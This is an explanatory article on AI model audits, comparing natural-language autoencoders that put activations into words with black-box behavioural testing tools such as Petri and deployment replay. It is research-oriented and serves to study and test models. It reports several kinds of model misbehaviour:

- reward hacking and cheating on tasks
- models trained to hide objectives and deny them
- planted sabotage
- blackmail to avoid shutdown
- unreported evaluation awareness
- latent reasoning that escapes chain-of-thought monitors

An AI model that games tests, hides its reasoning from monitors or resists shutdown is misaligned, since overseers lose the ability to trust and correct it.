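# Reading a Language Model's Activations or Testing Its Behaviour: Natural-Language Autoencoders and Black-Box Evaluation in Model Audits

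## Two ways to examine a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word is, picking one and adding it to the text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way, as do the software agents that write code or send email on a user's behalf. A training process adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until it predicts text well. Because no programmer writes the rules by which the model picks words, nobody can simply look up why it does what it does.

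Developers, governments and independent researchers therefore audit models, ideally before release. An auditor can examine a model from outside, by giving it inputs and studying what it writes and does, or from inside, by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. Interpreting those numbers long required specialists. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method, the natural-language autoencoder, that turns them into ordinary sentences. Researchers disagree about how much these sentences add to careful testing from outside.

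### From a prompt to an answer

Software first splits a prompt, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, so the list for "is" can include information from "Dallas". Each layer also has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's list separately.

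Neither part overwrites the list. Each reads it and adds a result to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running total the name residual stream. For one token, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of layer $\ell$ as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

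Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream as it leaves. With four invented numbers for the token "is", one layer might do this:

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | (0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 0.1) |
| Attention adds | (0.6, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2) |
| MLP adds | (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2) |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | (1.1, −0.7, 0.4, 0.1) |

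The bottom row is an activation, the list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes at one layer for one token. Real activations are much longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A model of that size computes about 320 activations, or 1.3 million numbers, for the Dallas prompt, which is about ten tokens long.

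After the last layer the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. It uses only the vector at the last position, because attention looks backwards and no earlier position has access to the whole prompt. To get a score, the model multiplies that vector, number by number, with a list belonging to the candidate token and adds up the products. Suppose the toy vector comes from the last layer, the list for "Austin" is (2, −1, 0, 1) and the list for "Sacramento" is (1, 0, 0, −1). The scores are then 3.0 and 1.0. A function called softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the vocabulary held only these two words, "Austin" would get a probability of 88%. (Real models also rescale the vector first.)

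Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does answer "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model computes "Texas", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They traced a path inside the model from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the components that represented Texas and activated those that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is better evidence than the tracing because it changed the original model's answer, while the tracing relied on an approximate copy of the model. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

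A tester who sees only the answer "Austin" cannot tell whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step or had memorised the sentence. The tester could gather some evidence by asking about a hundred obscure towns, where a memorised sentence would not help.

### Why written reasoning counts as output

On harder questions, models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that while a model computes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

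A model's chain of thought is text that the model writes, and it can be read without access to the weights. It is therefore output, and black-box testing includes whatever written reasoning the developer shows. This output is unusually revealing because developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer and not the steps, so the steps can contain intentions that training has removed from the answer. For example, models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before cheating on a task.

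The text is still an incomplete record. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model can do the incriminating part of its reasoning in its activations and write something harmless, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions like the Dallas one without allowing any written working. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, now an older model, answered 46% of two-step questions and 18% of three-step questions correctly. When the test added meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, these figures rose to 60% and 34%. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on British government tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, also without written working, while earlier models managed six-minute problems.

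The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran those tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that oversight usually consists of one AI system reviewing another's actions and reasoning text, and that several of the properties this review depends on are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue as models become more intelligent.

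The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can train a model to write more informative reasoning, though it leaves open how well the gains survive further training. It also distinguishes three problems. A text may omit the relevant information, contain it in an illegible form, or state it clearly but be misjudged by the monitor. A better reader can help with the last two problems but not with omissions, which are the main reason an auditor might want to look at activations.

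### What an audit is meant to find out

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing a model for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating after something goes wrong. An auditor wants to know what the model does and why, and what information inside the model shapes its behaviour without appearing in its output.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) shows that one of these questions can be easier to answer than the other. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to add chocolate to recipes where it does not belong. A tester could notice this within an afternoon, but the reason is harder to find. The researchers had taught the model that reward models, the automated graders used in training, give high marks to recipes with chocolate. They had also trained it to seek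 high marks in general and never to admit doing so. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Because they know the flaw, they can check whether an auditor's answer is right.

Anthropic compares ordinary testing to the test King Lear set his daughters when he divided his kingdom according to how well they professed to love him. Two of them understood the test and told him what he wanted to hear. A model can likewise be "right for the wrong reasons", and its behaviour may then change once the test is over. The closest parallel in current models is evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested. Sometimes the model's output mentions that it may be in a test, and a tester can take this into account. When the output doesn't mention it, researchers call it unverbalized evaluation awareness.

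### The methods on each side

Black-box evaluation means testing a model only through its inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning it shows. White-box access also includes the model's weights or activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reserves "white-box" for full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and calls partial access "grey-box". Some developers publish open weights, which anyone may download and run, so outsiders have white-box access to those models. For closed models such as Claude, the developer decides who gets white-box access.

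A researcher who has a model's activations may still not understand them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream's vector space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single number in a vector to stand for anything in particular. When researchers find meaning, they find it in combinations of numbers, and the main tools differ in how they look for those combinations.

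A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Each probe tests for one thing chosen in advance. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for instance, describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task to get a good score.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into a few active "features" from a large learned dictionary. If the dictionary held a "Texas" entry (1, −1, 0, 0) and a "capital city" entry (1, 0, 1, 0), the SAE would express the toy activation as 0.7 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, leaving 0.1 in the last position unexplained. A person or another model then has to label the features, usually by looking at the texts on which each one is most active.

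An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer an auditor's questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) use one to examine a model playing a game in which it gives hints about a secret word, "tree", but never says it. When asked about the model's activations, the oracle names both the game and the word.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The activation verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the activation reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to ask.

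### What an auditor with only the outputs might lose

Casper and colleagues think the loss is large. A model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so tests can find failures but cannot rule them out. Developers who know the tests can patch the model's behaviour on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking a model to explain its decisions does not solve this problem, because models' explanations often do not match how they reached those decisions.

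Their example is a model suspected of pandering to users' politics. A black-box auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with the activations can test whether a classifier could tell conservative users from liberal ones by the model's internal state. If none could, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers. The argument is good, but a failed classifier may only show that the auditor trained a poor one. Much of their wider case rests on other uses of white-box access, such as computing stronger attacks or retraining a model to bring out dormant abilities, and these do not show that anyone can read activations reliably.

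One reason to read a model's activations is that it may suspect it is being tested without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simulated scenario in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has a chance to blackmail him. In some runs Claude declined and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a different test, of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions showed signs of such suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never voiced it, compared with under 1% in real conversations. If those descriptions are right, good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence about behaviour in use than it looks.

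The case for testing behaviour instead is that a model affects the world only through its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box results necessarily reflect how a system behaves in practice, and that the method works whatever the system's internals look like. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Google went further while lobbying the European Union in 2021, arguing that input/output auditing would always be a better check on performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and it concerns source code rather than weights and activations. The argument that black-box results reflect behaviour in practice is more serious, but it assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as it does under test, and evaluation awareness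 puts that in doubt.

This side's better argument is that internal readings are hard to verify. NLA descriptions contain confabulations, which are false claims presented as if they came from the activation. One description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. An auditor can catch that error by looking at the text, but cannot check a claim about what the model suspected this way. Activation oracles raise a related problem. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have learned as much by reading the text. In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind judged that most of the tools then available "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026).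 That was five months before NLAs appeared, so the judgement concerns older tools.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model's beliefs are unobservable and that they have no ground truth to compare with, so they tested their measure of evaluation awareness indirectly. They changed the inputs in ways that should make a model more or less suspicious, for example by rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic, and the measure moved as they predicted. This supports using the measure to compare sets of transcripts, but an auditor with a single alarming sentence about one activation still needs another way to check whether it is true.

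## How black-box behavioural evaluation works

The simplest black-box test is a fixed list of prompts. A tester sends each one to the model, a grader (usually another language model) marks the answers, and the tester reports the share that failed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a list of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Such lists make models easy to compare. But Challenging Prompts covers only failures already seen, and OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so a 5% failure score does not mean that 5% of users' conversations will go wrong.

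Some behaviours cannot be tested with a single prompt. To find out whether a model would blackmail someone to protect its goals, a tester has to build a scenario with a fictional company, an inbox for the model to manage, a tool for sending email and, somewhere in the inbox, an opportunity to misbehave, which researchers call a honeypot. The tester then has to run the model, read the transcripts and revise the scenario, and doing all of this by hand is slow.

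### Automated investigators

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, leaves most of this work to other models. An audit goes as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in plain language of what to test.
2. An auditor model plans a scenario, writes the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and invents tools for it.
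3. The auditor plays the user. It also makes up the results of the target's tool calls, so an email that the target "sends" goes nowhere. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and cites the messages behind each score.
5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

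Petri comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, according to *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool. A full run, with up to 30 turns per conversation, typically takes a few hours. Petri needs only an interface to the target model. Anthropic's first published comparison using Petri covered 14 models from several companies. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

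The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour. A single bad transcript is stronger evidence, since it proves that the model can fail in that way. In a later set of case studies, Anthropic says that the relevance of such a transcript to real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model would act the same.

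Automated auditors also miss problems. Anthropic once tested its audit process on three models it had trained to commit sabotage and two harmless ones. The automated agent working by itself identified one of the three sabotage models, while a human auditor using such tools identified all three.

### Finding causes by changing the prompt

A tester who has found a failure can investigate it by changing one detail of the prompt and comparing the failure rates before and after. Models choose words partly at random, so the tester collects the same large number of answers to each version.

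In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigators renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had evidently misled the model.

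An AI agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, and a complete investigation cost about $1–2. However, an edit may change more than one thing, and some outputs, such as the name of a story's hero, may change with any rewording. Karvonen and colleagues therefore filtered out confounded and unstable cases, and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Even a clean experiment shows only which part of the input mattered, not how the model computed its output from that input.

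Anthropic applied the same logic to whole scenarios. Its researchers had models act as agents in fictional companies, hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files and watched whether the models reported it to outsiders. The researchers then removed one element at a time. Reporting fell most when they removed the model's explicit permission to act on its own, and fell less when the company's leaders were no longer complicit. Some models also reported companies for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean. This suggests that they were responding more to the scenario's resemblance to a familiar whistleblower story than to any harm.

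A tester can also ask the model about its behaviour, but a denial is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave models hidden behaviours and asked about them. Models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations confessed about 9% of the time, and models that had learned it from synthetic documents about 51%. After further training against confessing, the rates fell to 1–2%. A model's explanation is more useful as a hypothesis. If the model attributes its behaviour to the parameter names, the tester can rename them and check whether the behaviour changes.

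A model's written reasoning can supply hypotheses in the same way, though it is incomplete. Karvonen and colleagues ran their procedure on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even when the reasoning was visible.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent trials and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

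$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. For a language model, 3,000 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If people then use the model ten million times, that bound allows up to 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to ten failures would take three million clean trials.

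The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection was. If a judge model detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/$n$.

Scores are also not always independent trials. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran the same 181 seed scenarios on every target, and three judges graded each conversation. This produced 1,086 scores per target from only 362 conversations, with two conversations per scenario. Using 1,086 as the number of trials in the formula would give a bound that is much too low.

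Finding an unfamiliar kind of failure takes even more data, because one odd answer among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out new misbehaviours only above a rate of about 0.003%, or about 290 cases in ten million, whereas the simple formula would have given 43 in ten million.

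### When tests and real use differ

A bound from 3,000 trials applies to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. It carries over to real use only if the test prompts resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way on both.

Rare triggers break the first condition. One of the AuditBench models gives nothing but enthusiastic praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. If none of the test prompts mentions working at Anthropic, the model will pass any number of them. Drawing prompts at random from real traffic makes the bound valid again, but a low overall failure rate can still hide the problem. If one user in 10,000 works at Anthropic, a model that fails every time for those users has an overall failure rate of only 0.01%. An auditing agent found this trigger by having the model write users' messages. Some of them began by introducing the user as an Anthropic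 researcher, and when the agent sent these back, the model responded with the praise.

Evaluation awareness breaks the second condition. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Spotting a test when asked does not prove that a model thinks about being tested unprompted or changes its behaviour. But in alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

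Because a model can recognise a test without saying so, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does not count a lack of remarks about being tested as evidence that the model is unaware. Running more trials does not help, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass all the tests it recognises, whether there are 3,000 or three million.

### Making tests more realistic

Testers have responded by making their scenarios more lifelike. They can remove clues that come from careless simulation, such as implausible users or tool results that contradict each other. Other clues are essential to the scenario. For example, a model that suddenly has unusual authority and access to secrets may well conclude that it is in a test, but a test of how it uses them has to provide both.

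For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages for realism before they reach the target. These changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. The figure covers only awareness that the models expressed, so the effect on unspoken awareness is unknown. The researchers had also hidden the honeypots better, and as a side effect some models apparently didn't notice them, which looks like good behaviour in the scores.

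Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism without relying on the target's own statements. They gave a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was the test. The "realism win rate" is the share of audits that the judge mistakes for the real transcript, so 50% would mean that it does no better than chance. In coding tasks designed to elicit cheating, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly in the more realistic versions. This is mildly reassuring about the less realistic tests, though the judge still identified two thirds of the improved ones.

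The same resources did little for a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15%. Adding the resources to the new version raised it to 19%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar problem in ordinary chat, where better-written prompts did not make whole audits more convincing because the harmful subject and the odd structure of the conversation gave them away. Sonnet 4.5 was also more likely to mistake a genuine conversation for a test if the user was asking for something harmful.

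Coding agents can be tested more directly with Dish, an extension of Petri that runs the target inside the software customers use, with its real system prompt and tools. Meridian Labs expects the results to be closer to the deployed agent's behaviour. Because Dish tests the whole product, it can reveal failures that arise only when the model, its instructions and its tools are combined, which a study of the model alone might miss.

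### Replaying real conversations

In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI tests an unreleased model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. It takes recent conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. Graders count the misbehaviour in the new answers to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. OpenAI can then check the forecast against real use.

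When the real rate of some prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce.

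Replay also largely removes the signs of a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones, but it was continuing conversations it had written itself. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that models' judgements of whether a conversation is a test depend on which company's model wrote it, and that this persisted after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. A developer replaying its own earlier models' conversations may avoid most of this problem, but an outsider using another company's data may not.

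Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because an untested agent with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the agent's tools, using a copy of the original code and a record of past tool results. When the simulating model had these resources, a judge did no better than chance at telling simulated work from real work.

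Outsiders can try replay with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Outsiders also usually have to grade responses without seeing the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

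Even OpenAI's replays are likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, so the company still uses adversarial testing to look for rare but severe failures.

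## How a natural-language autoencoder puts an activation into words

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input into a compact description, called a code, and then reconstruct the input from that code. The code is usually a list of numbers that only the network's second half can use. In a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a passage of English, which a person can also read.

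Anthropic acknowledges that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check whether a description of it is right. The design gets around this by having a second model try to rebuild the activation from the description, then measuring how close the result is to the original. A close match means the description carried a good deal of information about the activation, but the description may still be false when read as ordinary English.

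### The two halves

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target, the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed.

The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation where a model normally receives a word. Its prompt contains one placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector in four or five short passages. Software replaces the token's embedding, the list of numbers that initially represents it, with the activation. The AV processes the activation through its layers along with the rest of the prompt, then writes its explanation.

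Activations from deep inside a model are usually much larger than embeddings. In their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale each activation to a fixed size typical of its layer rather than to the size of an embedding. They suspect that a large vector passes through the AV's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. They did not study this carefully, but the AV's performance depended noticeably on the size they chose.

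The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only the explanation, in a short prompt that presents it as a text to summarise. The AR has no layers beyond the one the activation came from. Hugging Face's *NLA Models*, a download page for published NLAs, lists 71 billion parameters for the AV of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 47 billion for the AR, which stops at layer 53.

The AR's activation at the last token of its prompt has the same number of entries as the target's activation, but it is computed from a description rather than the original text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these two kinds of vector lie in different regions of the same space. The AR therefore ends with an affine map, which moves its vector into the target's region by multiplying it by a learned matrix and adding a learned vector.

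### Scoring the reconstruction

The training loss is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $z$ is an explanation the AV writes for it, and $AR(z)$ is the vector the AR rebuilds from $z$. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of $h$ and $AR(z)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations and over the explanations the AV might write for each one, since its word choice is partly random.

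The loss is hard to interpret by itself, because a set of activations that all resemble one another is easy to rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE). This compares the loss with the error of a method that ignores the explanation and always returns the average activation, $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

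Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.4), and each has a squared distance of 0.20 from it. If the AR rebuilds them as (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6), each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.08. The FVE is then 1 − 0.08/0.20, or 0.6.

The activations and reconstructions in this example all have length 1 because the real method rescales activations to length 1 before comparing them. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that the score then depends only on a vector's direction, so training does not reward the AV for conveying an activation's length.

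The FVE formula compares vectors and doesn't check whether an explanation's sentences are true, so an FVE of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the explanation is true. FVE is also a poor guide to which of two models has the more useful NLA. Of the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information.

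### Training the pair

An untrained AV writes nonsense, since it has never received a deep activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. They then show each shortened text to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask it to list the four or five features that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next.

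One of these texts describes mass arrests at the Korean royal court in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude notes the formal style of a historical chronicle, predicts an account of the next day's cabinet meeting, and ends by stating that "Jos" must continue as "Joseon Dynasty". The AV learns to write this summary from the activation alone, and the AR learns to produce the activation from the summary alone. Training on many such examples typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

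Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might compute. The researchers write that their prompt deliberately "leads the witness", and that this inevitably introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary documents, because in chat transcripts Claude might have speculated about the assistant's thoughts.

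After the warm start the two halves train together. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, each step goes as follows:

1. The AV writes a group of explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The AR rebuilds the activations from these explanations, and the training software adjusts its weights to reduce the error. This is ordinary regression, because the correct answer is known.
3. The software adjusts the AV's weights so that explanations with a smaller reconstruction error become more likely.

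The AV needs reinforcement learning because regression would require a correct explanation to copy, and none exists. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each attempt. For the open models, training compares the scores within a group of explanations of the same activation, so the AV learns which ones worked best. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used groups of eight for an NLA on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and *Exploring Generalization in NLAs*, a small replication on an older Qwen model, used groups of four.

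The reward is the negative logarithm of the error, which means that reducing the error from 0.4 to 0.2 earns as much as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1. The AV also pays a penalty for drifting away from its warm start, so it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log(\text{error})\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(AV \parallel AV_{\text{warm start}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the AV's next-word probabilities have moved from their values after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The logarithm may not be necessary. In informal experiments without it, training was slower, but the explanations were better written at the same FVE.

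The finished NLAs for Claude models reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Joint training raised the FVE for Google's Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71, and the Hugging Face download page for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists 0.752. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raises it about as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000.

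### Where the idea came from

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente independently invented the NLA method during a fellowship at Anthropic, and Roger later advised the project.

Chalnev arrived at nearly the same method at about the same time, in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev compares cycle consistency to translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should end up close to the original. Chalnev trained a pair on Qwen3-8B and limited each description to 128 tokens. The warm start used questions about activations and the prediction of nearby words, but no summaries by Claude. The pair reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8, a measure of the angle between the original and rebuilt vectors. This is not comparable to an FVE of 0.8, because cosine similarity doesn't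 account for how well the average activation would have scored.

Chalnev thought the descriptions were often plausible, but that they were usually guesses about the surrounding text and lost a lot of detail. Anthropic's team applied the idea to much larger models and tested whether it helped auditors.

### Reading an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked what Claude Opus 4.6 represents while it writes a rhyming couplet. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends in "a starving rabbit". They applied the NLA to the line break between the two. Attention looks only backwards, so the activation there cannot contain anything read from the second line. The explanation had five passages:

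| Passage, shortened | The actual text |
|---|---|
| A limerick or poem with a humorous punchline, in which a rabbit grabs a carrot | A comic couplet with a carrot, but no rabbit yet |
| A playful poetry collection with the header "Foolish poetry!" | The tone is right, but there is no such header |
| Amateur writing on various topics, including a line about a white jacket | No such line |
| A joke that reveals the animal at the end | The second line will end this way |
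| The final token is "rabbit", followed by a line break | There is a line break, but the word before it is "it" |

The quotations are mostly invented, but the word "rabbit" occurs in all five passages. The last one presents it as already written, although the model would not write it until the end of the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model had planned its rhyme.

Another possible explanation is that the AV worked out the rhyme itself. It is also a language model, and could have done this if it could tell from the activation that the text was a comic poem about a carrot and ended in "grab it". As evidence against this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and used the difference to alter the target's activation, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

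The explanations for a text about Korean historical records also got the subject right but some details wrong. They correctly described the text as being about records of the Joseon dynasty, but wrongly described it as mentioning the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This error was close to the subject, since that is the Korean title of the dynasty's annals. Because of errors like these, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations mainly for their themes. They give more weight to a specific claim if it recurs in the explanations of several tokens.

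### Why explanations can be unreadable or false

In the loss formula, the explanation $z$ appears only inside $AR(z)$, so any text gives a low loss if the AR can turn it into the right vector. Suppose the AV swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in every explanation, and the AR swapped them back before using the text. The reconstructions and the FVE would not change, but a reader would conclude that Claude was planning to end the couplet with "mouse". Denamganaï proves that no consistent relabelling of this kind affects any reconstruction score, so a high score cannot show that the words have their usual meanings.

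An NLA could therefore score well and still be useless if it wrote in a private code. The same would be true if it copied out the text that produced the activation. The AR is largely a copy of the target, so it would compute much the same activation from the same text, and the auditor would learn nothing new.

Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it and still misdescribe what the activation does. Chalnev's results illustrate this. When the AR's counterpart in that work rebuilt vectors from 1,000 descriptions, the closest match was the correct activation 95.7% of the time. But descriptions commonly kept the structure of a situation and replaced the people and objects in it. For a word problem in which Alice gives away apples, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

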